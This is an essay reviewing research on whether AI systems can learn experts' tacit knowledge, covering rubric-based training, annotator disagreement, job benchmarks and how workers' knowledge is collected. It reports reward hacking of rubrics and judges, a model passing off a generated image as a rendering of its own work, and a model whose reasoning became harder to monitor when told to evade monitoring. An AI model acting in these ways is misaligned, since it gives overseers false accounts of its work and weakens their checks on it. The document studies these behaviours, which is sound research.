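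Their other experiment is closer to filling in a rubric. They had 243 students choose college courses, and some first rated every attribute of every course. The choices of students who did these ratings agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who just chose. Wilson and Schooler think that rating many attributes makes people's judgements more moderate, so the options seem more alike.

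The jam result is weaker than its fame suggests. According to The MIT Press Reader, most of the students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have partly forgotten the taste. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much. None of the students were trained tasters, who have a vocabulary for what they notice.

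Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked 80 golfers to sink three putts in a row, then had half of them spend five minutes describing what they had done while the rest did an unrelated verbal task. When they all tried again, describing had no clear effect on the weaker golfers, but the better golfers who had described their putting needed about twice as many putts as the better golfers who had not. The better golfers were amateurs, and in the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* Anderson suggests that professionals may be less vulnerable if they have often practised talking about their game.

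In a later experiment with 80 complete beginners, describing the skill hurt the performance of those who had learned from difficult putts, and who had tried out more conscious strategies, but had no clear effect on those who had learned from easy ones. If describing mainly damages skill that people can't put into words, it should have hurt the easy-putt group more. However, the difference between the groups was too uncertain to settle the matter.

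Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied expertise, defended verbal reports. He argued that people can safely say whatever is passing through their minds, whereas verbal overshadowing experiments prescribe what they must talk about (Ericsson, 2002). Fox, Ericsson and Best later combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud left performance practically unchanged, while asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved it on average. *Tell Us What You Really Think* reports that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a verbal reasoning test either, though other experiments have found some harm in face recognition and insight puzzles.

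For training a machine, the order of the work matters more than whether explaining a skill makes the expert worse at it afterwards. If a doctor chooses the better of two answers and then explains why, the explanation can't have altered her choice. If she has to score eight criteria first, she may choose differently, as the students did with their courses. Researchers have seen annotators' judgements shift in this way. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports that asking annotators to draw on their own experience changed the reasons they gave for their labels and led them to more varied interpretations, without making them more tentative. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people changed their ratings of how plausible an answer was after reading a language model's argument about it, so experts who see a model's reasoning before they judge may be swayed too. But these experiments measured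 only the labels, so it is still an inference that models trained on such labels turn out worse.

### Reasons that were not the reasons

In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson reported that people often can't say what influenced them. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, virtually everybody denied that it mattered.

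In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings, and those who saw the cold version insisted that these traits had made them dislike him. Similarly, an annotator who dislikes an answer may give it low rubric scores for clarity and accuracy, and sincerely believe that she dislikes it because it is unclear and inaccurate.

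Persistent questioning does not reliably solve this. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of making a pendulum. When pressed, slightly less than a third said the swinging cord had given them the idea. Some people had seen a weight twirling on a cord before they saw the swinging cord. Maier had shown that this earlier hint was useless, but all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped. An interviewer who prompts a surgeon for a missing step could similarly get a plausible but wrong answer.

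The stockings study was an odd case because participants were explaining a difference in quality that did not exist. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists have drawn the wrong lesson from it by mistaking what introspection is supposed to reveal. Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran a fairer test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films, described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers used the choices to work out how much each attribute had actually mattered.

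The weights people said they gave to attributes correlated with their real weights at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without these people. Participants also knew their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices did, so they were not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. They were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

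This supports using rubrics, within limits. A claims assessor given nine factors can probably say fairly well which ones count most. But Morris and colleagues had already put all the relevant factors into words. It is harder for an expert to notice that a factor exists. Eye specialists looked at retinas for years without noticing the cues that distinguish men's eyes from women's.

Written reasons in AI datasets may also fail to show how a decision was made. According to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), people who build such datasets typically give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it, so the annotators are explaining a decision somebody else made. Even when annotators choose their own labels, their reasons can change while the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares how annotators judge the same statement against a written description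 and against a picture. In one example, an annotator rejected a statement about a girl, first because she was playing and not learning a new program, and then because her parents were not in the picture. Both reasons could be true, since the evidence had changed, but the labels alone would not show that the reason was different.

Some results suggest that poor explanations harm the models trained on them. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that training a model on carefully written human solutions did not make it reason at length, even after several rounds of improvement, but training on a small number of solutions from a reasoning model did. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models learned more from other models' reasoning than from human reasoning, even when all of the other models' answers were wrong.

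But having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also helped. Paraphrasing can't make a false account of someone's thinking true, so part of the trouble was probably that the human solutions were written in an unfamiliar style. Most of the problems were also in mathematics and programming, where a solution can be valid even if its author found it another way. The worry that the mistaken reasons experts give would mislead a model about, say, medicine still comes mainly from psychology.

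### What a rubric leaves out

Suppose a client asks a lawyer whether to sue a neighbour over a strip of garden. Answer A says in a few sentences that the case would cost more than the land is worth, mentions the law on boundaries and recommends mediation. Answer B explains the law, the time limit and the evidence required, and mentions mediation at the end. The lawyer prefers A because it stops the client from making an expensive mistake.

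Her rubric, however, gives three points for the law, three for the time limit, two for the evidence and two for mediation. She left out the advice not to sue because it seemed too obvious to list. A scores 5 out of 10 and B scores 10, so their rewards are 0.5 and 1.

Developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the model can give only these two answers, the ideal result of such training is:

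odds of B after training = odds of B before × e^((r_B − r_A)/β)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out giving each answer half the time and β is 0.25, the odds of B rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The model then gives B about 88 per cent of the time, although the lawyer would choose A every time.

She could add six points for advising the client not to sue. A would then score 11 out of 16 and B 10, and training would slightly favour A. But a long answer that left the advice until its third page could still score all 16. To prevent that, she would have to add a criterion on length or emphasis, and she may not think of it until she sees such an answer.

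In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues observed much the same thing in real training. They trained a small model on medical questions with rubrics, then had three frontier models compare its answers with those it gave before training. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions, but without them they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

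After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9 per cent rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could be bloated or misleading. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses this as a case study of what it calls rubric exploitation, in which a model satisfies the criteria but violates their spirit.

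The experiment has two limitations. A language model generated the training rubrics, so we can't blame experts for what the rubrics left out. The judges were also language models, although they agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided, with 76 per cent of their weight on what an answer contains, but the trained model showed the same pattern on them.

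Models can also exploit the judge that applies the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, as the judge, and had three stronger judges check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met. The three unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these early in training and 65 per cent by the end. Often a criterion required two things and GPT-4o-mini had accepted an answer with only one. With a better training judge, the share they unanimously rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

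A rubric can still be useful as a minimum standard. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose follow-ups to 15 of their papers and to state what a successful one would have to achieve. An AI system drafted rubrics from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. Nine AI agents then wrote 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions. When scientists read papers themselves, they found that the rubrics had caught most of the major weaknesses but missed the most in places where the scientists had the most to say. Lee and colleagues present the criteria only as necessary conditions, which seems right, because fabricated results make any paper bad, but an honest and complete paper may still not be worth reading.

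In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI judge's overall choice of research plan matched that of the majority of three experts 75.3 per cent of the time, while another judge's matched 50 per cent of the time. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), AI and human graders of physics exams agreed most on criteria with explicit rules, such as recognising a standard equation, and less on those that needed interpretation. Human graders also found the interpretive criteria harder to mark consistently, so a developer who keeps only the reliable criteria will tend to remove the ones that depend most on judgement.

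Rubrics written for a particular field help. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared three kinds of rubric for grading reviews of research and preferred the one adapted to their discipline in 85 per cent of cases. But the resulting scores matched the experts' judgement less well for a review's content than for its outline or references.

### Criteria that change during grading

Most graders, like the lawyer, add criteria after reading bad answers. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched developers grade language model output and found that the developers kept revising their criteria as they read. One participant said that people "know a bad output when they see it". Teachers do the same when they update a marking scheme after noticing a common error, and may then have to regrade earlier work.

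Criteria drift can be a kind of elicitation. PUFF's lung specialist also corrected his rules when they led to wrong diagnoses, and nobody thought the corrected rules were less genuine. But in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing a model's output. They may have realised something about their own standards, or just reacted to the way one model tends to write.

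A developer could tell these two possibilities apart by having experts apply the revised rubric to work from a different source, such as a colleague's. If the new criteria still help predict which work the experts prefer, the criteria probably reflect a real standard. In either case, a rubric fixed before training is likely to go out of date, since training changes the model's answers and may produce faults that the rubric's author has never seen.

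### When experts disagree for good reasons

Developers commonly average experts' ratings, assuming that individual errors will cancel out. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with three certified psychiatrists. Each used the same rubric and instructions to rate 360 replies that language models had written to invented people with mental health problems.

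The psychiatrists barely agreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit disorder. Their ratings differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

Interviews suggested why. One psychiatrist put safety first, another wanted above all to keep the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. All three could defend their ratings. Suppose a cautious psychiatrist gives 5 to a reply that refers a suicidal person to a crisis line and 1 to a reply that keeps the person talking, and a colleague does the reverse. Both replies average 3, so a vague reply that does a little of each, and that both psychiatrists rate 3.5, would score higher than the reply either of them recommends.

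This was a small study, and the psychiatrists judged single replies without the history or body language they normally rely on. Missing context also made physicians disagree more in HealthBench, where differences in personal strictness hardly mattered. But the HealthBench physicians were judging whether an answer met a given criterion. Two psychiatrists can agree that a reply mentions a crisis line and still disagree about whether it should have. A rubric can therefore make experts seem to agree more than they do, because its author has already decided what a reply should include.

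Jafari and colleagues showed that the disagreement exists in the material developers use. They warn that models trained on averaged ratings may behave incoherently, but this is an inference, because they did not train a model to test it.

The choice of annotators could bias the result even before their answers are averaged. Mercor favours people who write clear rubrics, and most of its experts seem to do the work on the side. Participants in *Arguments that Alter Minds* needed an approval rate of at least 99 per cent on earlier online tasks. That keeps out careless workers, but it may also exclude careful ones whose answers differ from what clients expect.

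If psychiatrists who value engagement are less willing to train chatbots, their view will be underrepresented, and hiring more annotators in the same way will not correct this. Annotators could plausibly differ from others in their profession in such ways, but none of these works measured whether they do. A developer could check this by asking a random sample from a professional register to judge the same cases and comparing their answers with those of its paid annotators.

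### What has been tried

Experts can rank whole answers without giving reasons, and the jam experiment offers some evidence that people judge better that way. A ranking would have captured the lawyer's preference for A. Rankings are also a useful check on rubrics, since the judges who noticed that the medical answers had become worse were working without one. But reward models trained on rankings have their own bias toward length and formatting. A direct test would train one model on experts' rankings and another on the same experts' rubrics, then have different experts compare the models' answers blind. None of the studies above did this.

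Mahmoud and colleagues tested ways to repair rubric training. Replacing the weaker judge with a better one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. They also found a way to tell when to stop training. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the weaker judge's scores kept climbing. The measure helps when the judge is poor, but it can't reveal a quality missing from the rubric.

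*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some of a rubric's criteria at random during training, so that the rubric the model works towards keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such methods leave the rubric's faults in place, and instead repairs the rubric before training. Both approaches still need someone who can recognise good work.

Expert review of contested cases has worked where there was a right answer, as when Bridgewater's investors corrected the contractors' labels. Disagreements like the psychiatrists' need different treatment. *GrowLoop* (2026) separates conversations on which three experts agree from those on which they don't. It tests the automated judge for agreement with the experts only on the first group. On the rest, it accepts a well-argued score within the experts' range. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) goes further by training models to reproduce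 each annotator's way of explaining a judgement. A developer would still have to decide whose approach a chatbot should follow when somebody mentions suicide, but the choice would be deliberate.

Researchers can also record what experts do while they judge. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read two answers before choosing the better one. Annotators who reread the text agreed with one another more often, while those who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed more. The link between agreement and the reasons they gave was weaker and could have been chance. A developer could use these records to find hard cases without asking anyone to explain them, then send those cases to more experts.

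## Does learned expertise hold up in unfamiliar cases?

The best remaining argument against machines learning expertise is that, even if they can learn the usual pattern from records, experts are most needed when that pattern fails. Orr's technicians traced a fault that their manual had missed, and Collins stresses that a community keeps adjusting its standards. A machine trained on past decisions might not be able to diagnose a new fault or keep up with changing standards.

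### Rare cases, new conditions and new standards

Distribution shift can arise in professional work in several ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer trains a model to accept or refuse water-damage claims, using 1,000 past decisions from a mild coastal region. Only ten of them involve frozen pipes. The model then decides 98 per cent of ordinary claims correctly but only 30 per cent of frozen-pipe claims. Because frozen-pipe claims are rare on the coast, the model's overall accuracy there is still 97.3 per cent, and the insurer could miss how badly it handles them.

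The insurer then starts selling policies in the mountains, where frozen pipes cause three claims in ten. Accuracy drops to 77.6 per cent, although neither the model nor the right answer to any claim has changed. The frequency of each situation s, written P(s), is different, but P(a | s), the chance that a good assessor takes action a in that situation, is the same.

Later a court rules that policies must cover leaks hidden behind a wall. Photographs that used to justify refusing a claim now justify paying it, so P(a | s) itself has changed. Because the standard of good work is new, the better the model learned the old decisions, the more reliably it gets these claims wrong.

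The insurer can handle rare cases by interviewing assessors about them or passing them to a person. It needs new records for the mountains, but the old ones remain useful. After the ruling, the old records of hidden leaks are misleading, and collecting more of them would make things worse.

People have these problems too. An assessor from the coast knows little about frozen pipes, but she will probably realise this and ring a colleague.

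ExploitBench, a computer security test in which models have to turn known software flaws into working attacks, gives some idea of how much familiarity can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model of that name scored 100 per cent on the standard version and 39 per cent on flaws from June to August 2026. The company's previous model fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. OpenAI built the newer set because models might have met the older flaws in training. The newer flaws may also be harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. Even so, 39 per cent is a high score for such recent flaws, and GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

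### Tests of whole jobs

Most AI tests consist of separate questions with known answers. Since 2025, several groups have built tests from whole pieces of professional work.

When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best model matched or beat professionals' work in just under half of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a top score of 74 per cent by February 2026. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, which collects published results, gives 84.9 per cent for the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI left GDPval out of its results tables for GPT-6 Astra. On GDPval-AA v2, a variant of the test, Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 points and Claude Opus 5 at 1,824 in September. Such points rank models against one another and cannot show how they compare with people, as Brand and Burnham explain of the original GDPval-AA.

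The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as animated advertisements and floor plans. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. Human judges decide whether a model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. An earlier figure of 16.1 per cent covered only 218 projects because American export controls interrupted the evaluation, as 凤凰网 reported in July 2026. Better test conditions probably explain some of the rise. The first models had an hour per project and little of the software they needed, while the latest had up to 24 hours and a second AI agent that criticised their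 drafts.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,000 computer-based tasks, built with over 250 industry experts. When the test launched in June, systems fully completed less than 1 per cent of the hardest tier on average. In September OpenAI reported 59.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but this is probably a different measure, such as an average that includes easier tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own employees' work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI agents three real tasks, and they failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the testing to more of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported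 on six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | Score at launch | Latest result | Source of latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Just under 50% | 84.9% | *LLM Benchmark Watch* |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Agents' Last Exam | Under 1% (hardest tier) | 59.3% (probably another measure) | OpenAI |
| Epoch's own work | 65% of the rubric | No model met the standard for an employee | Hong |

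The Epoch results show why partial credit can be misleading. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the criteria may be useless if the budget is among the criteria it misses.

### What the models lacked

The Center for AI Safety found that models on the Remote Labor Index were no less successful at jobs that took freelancers longer. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, we might expect models to do worst on those jobs. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game as it runs, but finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

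Some failures had little to do with professional judgement. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model, then passed off an attractive picture from an image generator as a rendering of that model. An architect's unwritten knowledge would not have fixed this, because GPT-5.5 had not modelled the design in the picture.

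Another client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but close inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone had a simple rounded design, which the Center calls low-effort. Fable 5 may well have lacked the standard of finish that jewellers share. A jeweller would probably notice the prongs even if the brief didn't mention them.

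The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent, but the agent was too lenient with work from newer systems. The Center had tuned it on work by four older systems until it accepted about as many projects as people did, roughly 3 per cent. On GPT-5.5's work, people then accepted 6.25 per cent of projects and the agent 17.9 per cent. On Claude Opus 4.8's, people accepted 8.33 per cent and the agent 18.8 per cent. The agent still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The standard had not changed, but the newer work differed from the work used for tuning, a problem known as distribution shift. Older systems probably failed in obvious ways, while newer ones produced work that looked finished. To find the faults, a judge has to open the files in professional software and use it competently, which AI agents still do poorly.

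The design of these tests mostly rules out another possible explanation, missing context. GDPval's graders rated 89 per cent of its public tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), which describes a newer test built from messy healthcare and finance records. Brand and Burnham point out that neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index makes a model work within a company's wider policies and strategy. A model also can't ask the client a question partway through either test. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, but a test without a client can't measure this skill.

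*APEX-Agents* resembles office work more closely, because it includes duplicate files and half-finished work for other clients. In February the best model scored 30 per cent on it, compared with 74 per cent on GDPval, even though its tasks took people an average of two hours and GDPval's took seven. The messy context may explain some of the gap, but Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and it scores answers against a rubric, whereas GDPval compares them with a professional's. To separate these causes, testers would have to run the same tasks twice, once with all the files and once with only the relevant ones.

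### Ford's veterans

Managers at Ford identified experience as the missing element. Rosenholtz reports in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce high quality. Poon added that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

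Ford added about 350 veteran engineers over three years. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they train junior staff, reprogram AI tools that work badly, and run compulsory weekly reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. Ford's statement refers to "internal promotions or new talent", and GoAuto writes that Ford brought back, hired or promoted them, although many headlines said that Ford had rehired them all.

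Poon's account is good first-hand evidence that written requirements were not enough. A requirement covers what a part must do, but probably not how earlier versions broke. An engineer who has worked on several generations of a car remembers some of those failures. Much of this knowledge may be unwritten but still possible to put into words, since veterans can evidently explain a good deal of it to junior engineers in a meeting.

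The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) argues that the veterans came to improve the machines, not to replace them. Improving them was part of the job, but nobody outside Ford can tell how well it worked because the company has not published the AI tools' error rates from before and after the veterans came. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a 2026 survey of new-car quality by the research firm JD Power, but the veterans' own design reviews could have caused this even if the AI tools had not improved. Ford had also put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager in 2023, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, mostly credits hard work and attention to detail.

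The AI does seem useful for narrower checks. Ford has more than 1,000 cameras, built from ordinary smartphones, that inspect things like hose and electrical connections in 33 plants and alert the operator to a fault. A loose hose looks much the same from one day to the next, which makes it a much more familiar case than a design that will crack after four winters.

### Learning what could have been stated

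Ford relied too much on what it had written down. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued in 2021 that AI researchers were making the opposite mistake, a trend he called Polanyi's revenge. Learning from examples had succeeded with faces and speech, where nobody can state the rules, and researchers then applied it to tasks where people can state them. His example is a program that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when it could have started from the puzzle's simple rules.

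His objection is about safety as well as waste. A system that forms its own concepts from raw data has no reason to form the ones people use, so people can't easily follow its reasoning or give it advice. He cites an approved skin-cancer detector that could be misled by surgeons' ink marks beside harmless moles. A dermatologist could warn a colleague about the ink in one sentence, but the system had no way to use such a warning.

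The court ruling on hidden leaks would cause the same trouble. In an expert system, a programmer could find the rule about leaks, change it and check the change by reading it. In a model trained only on past decisions, the old practice is spread across millions of numbers, so the insurer would have to collect new decisions, retrain the model and test it on sample claims to see whether it still followed the old practice.

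This part of the argument is out of date, because developers now combine stated rules with examples and feedback. The insurer could add the ruling to a language model's instructions the same afternoon. Bridgewater's investors improved the frontier models' accuracy in the same way. For one programming test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a short list of house rules, such as reusing existing code and avoiding unnecessary test files. Kambhampati had wanted systems that accept such advice, so the change supports his view of how they should work.

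Language models are still harder to check than expert systems. An expert system has to apply the rules its programmer writes, whereas a language model may overlook or misread an instruction. An auditor could look for such lapses in the model's written reasoning. But in tests where OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI adds that the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. An insurer would be wise to check a sample of the model's decisions as well as its reasons.

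### Can a machine join a working community?

Instructions help only if somebody notices that practice has changed and writes the change down. Professionals often pick up such changes from colleagues without any announcement. Developers can give a model some of the same information in several ways. With retrieval, the model searches a firm's files whenever it gets a question, so its answer can draw on a memo written the day before. A model with memory keeps notes on its own earlier work. Continued training changes the model itself, using new decisions and corrections.

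A model's notes can now preserve the kind of detail that the technicians Orr studied passed on in stories. In long programming sessions, OpenAI's earlier models repeatedly compressed their history into a summary and could lose the reason a fix had failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep separate notes and search the earlier record.

None of this guarantees that an AI system will keep up with changes. Retrieval cannot find information that nobody filed, and it may return the old guidance on hidden leaks along with the new. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes LongMemEval, a test that includes questions about user information that has since changed. The test is relevant to the insurer's problem, but it is easier to remember that a fact has changed than to change how one works.

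Tests of learning on the job are only beginning to appear. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) argues that most tests of long tasks end as soon as the model reaches the goal, so they can't show whether it would use its experience to do better later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a test with connected professional assignments, where what a model learns from one can help with the next. If scores rise over the series, the model has learned from its own work, but it would still have to learn from other people's work to keep up with a profession.

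After the court ruling, an insurer could test this by giving one copy of a model the old instructions, another access to the firm's files, and a third the files plus every correction that assessors make to its decisions. After six months, it could compare all three with a newly hired assessor on claims for hidden leaks. If the third copy did as well as the new assessor, it would have gained from information the skill that Collins attributes to membership.

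Collins might reply that members also help to set the standard. Under the ruling, it is unclear whether a leak behind a loose tile counts as hidden, so assessors argue about such claims until they more or less agree. A machine can follow the outcome without taking part in the argument, as long as enough assessors still handle claims for the argument to take place.

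## Will experts hand their knowledge over, and who will learn it next?

A machine that learns from assessors' corrections needs assessors who are willing to share them, and the profession needs new assessors when the old ones retire. Employers were trying to collect workers' knowledge long before computers. *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), by the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, described factories where men had learned their trades by word of mouth or by watching one another. They might have fifty or a hundred ways of doing each step of a job, and hardly anyone had written them down. Taylor called this "rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge" every tradesman's main asset. He wanted managers to gather it, turn it into rules, and give each man written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. A man who finished on time would earn 30 to 100 per cent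 more.

Taylor believed that in nineteen out of twenty factories, men deliberately worked slowly while pretending to work fast. *The Principles of Scientific Management* adds that a workman who found a better method would almost inevitably keep it secret, because he could earn more as the only person using it. In Collins's terms, such a secret is relational tacit knowledge. A stopwatch is a poor way to uncover it, because the recorded time will be wrong if a man slows down while a manager times him.

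At the Bethlehem Steel Company, labourers each loaded about 12½ tons of iron a day for $1.15. Taylor calculated that a suitable man could load 47 tons and offered one $1.85 to do it, which was about 60 per cent more pay for nearly four times the work. The man kept his job because the company still needed somebody to carry the iron, but a professional who trains a machine can't count on still being needed afterwards.

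In a July 2026 Financial Times column, reprinted in The Straits Times, Sarah O'Connor argued that employers of white-collar staff now face Taylor's problem with less power to solve it. She reasons that general-purpose models lack the know-how in employees' heads and that employers can't extract it without the employees' active help. She concludes that workers with tacit knowledge should have more bargaining power than they expect, and that companies whose staff distrust them will struggle.

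Her argument works best for knowledge that leaves no record and takes effort to draw out. Written instructions from Bridgewater's experts made the models much more accurate, contrary to her claim that better prompts did not help. An employer may therefore get much of what it wants from a few memos. Employees also leave records on company computers whether or not they want to help.

### Recording the staff

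In April 2026 Meta announced software that would log its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally capture their screens, to train AI agents to use computers. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo in which the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

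More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the programme. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme because sensitive data had been visible to all employees, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Meta had suspended the programme by September. O'Connor was right that distrust would have serious consequences, but the petition had led only to optional pauses and a way to request exemptions, and the data exposure may have done more to stop the recording.

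In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it used AI and keystroke monitoring to choose people for layoffs, and that those with disabilities or on medical or parental leave suffered disproportionately (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). The case shows why staff might doubt an assurance like Meta's that the training data was "not used for any other purpose", though it is about discrimination and will not decide who owns what an employee knows.

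Some Chinese workers have resisted more quietly. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes a program called anti-distillation.skill, which replaces the insights in a worker's documents with "correct but useless nonsense" and saves the real version for the worker. The program attracted more than four million views, though many viewers may never have used it. A manager would have trouble spotting the substitution, because nothing in the document is false. To detect it, the company would have to check whether a newcomer or a model could do the job using the document. Caixin Global also reports that Chinese courts have begun to rule that introducing AI does not automatically entitle an employer to change someone's job without their agreement.

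### Selling by the hour

Contractors have at least agreed to sell what they know. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that specialised professionals can earn $100 an hour or more this way. But a high rate does not give bargaining power to someone who urgently needs the money. Katya, the contractor interviewed by 凤凰网, had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT when a recruiter offered her copywriting from $45 an hour. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. Most of the workers in the article used false names because they feared retaliation.

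*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists American data workers' complaints, including low wages, unpaid training time and sudden loss of access to work. It also discusses how these workers train AI to automate jobs. Contractors have sued Scale AI and Surge AI, alleging that the companies wrongly treated them as self-employed and underpaid them. These disputes are mostly about pay and conditions, and less about who may use the workers' knowledge afterwards.

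Actors have negotiated clearer terms. Under the agreement that ended their strike against video game companies in 2025, a company needs a performer's consent to use a digital replica. Performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike, which prevents the company from using their replicas to continue production without them. Insurance assessors could ask for a similar clause covering models trained on their decisions.

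### What refusing is worth

Suppose, as an illustration, that a specialist earns $30,000 a year more than she could without her skill, and expects this to last ten years. At 5 per cent interest, the extra income is worth this much today:

30,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ $232,000

A supplier offers her $150 an hour for 200 hours of annotation, or $30,000 in total. If the resulting model eliminated her extra income, she would have sold her skill for about an eighth of its $232,000 value. On money alone, she should refuse if she thinks taking part raises the chance of losing all that income by more than 13 percentage points (30,000 / 232,000 ≈ 0.13).

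Her decision will usually matter much less than that. Say 1,000 people have the same skill and the supplier needs any 20 of them. If 20 others have agreed, the model will be built whatever she does, and refusing only costs her the $30,000. If ten others have agreed, the model can't be completed even with her help, so she can take the money safely. Refusing protects her only if exactly 19 others accept and nobody takes her place. Each specialist who thinks it through alone will therefore tend to accept. The supplier then pays 20 people a total of $600,000, and the 1,000 specialists together could lose $232 million.

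A union that represented all the experts could demand far more money, or a share of the revenue. It would also have to win over specialists abroad, as well as retired specialists, who have no future earnings to protect and might enjoy the work.

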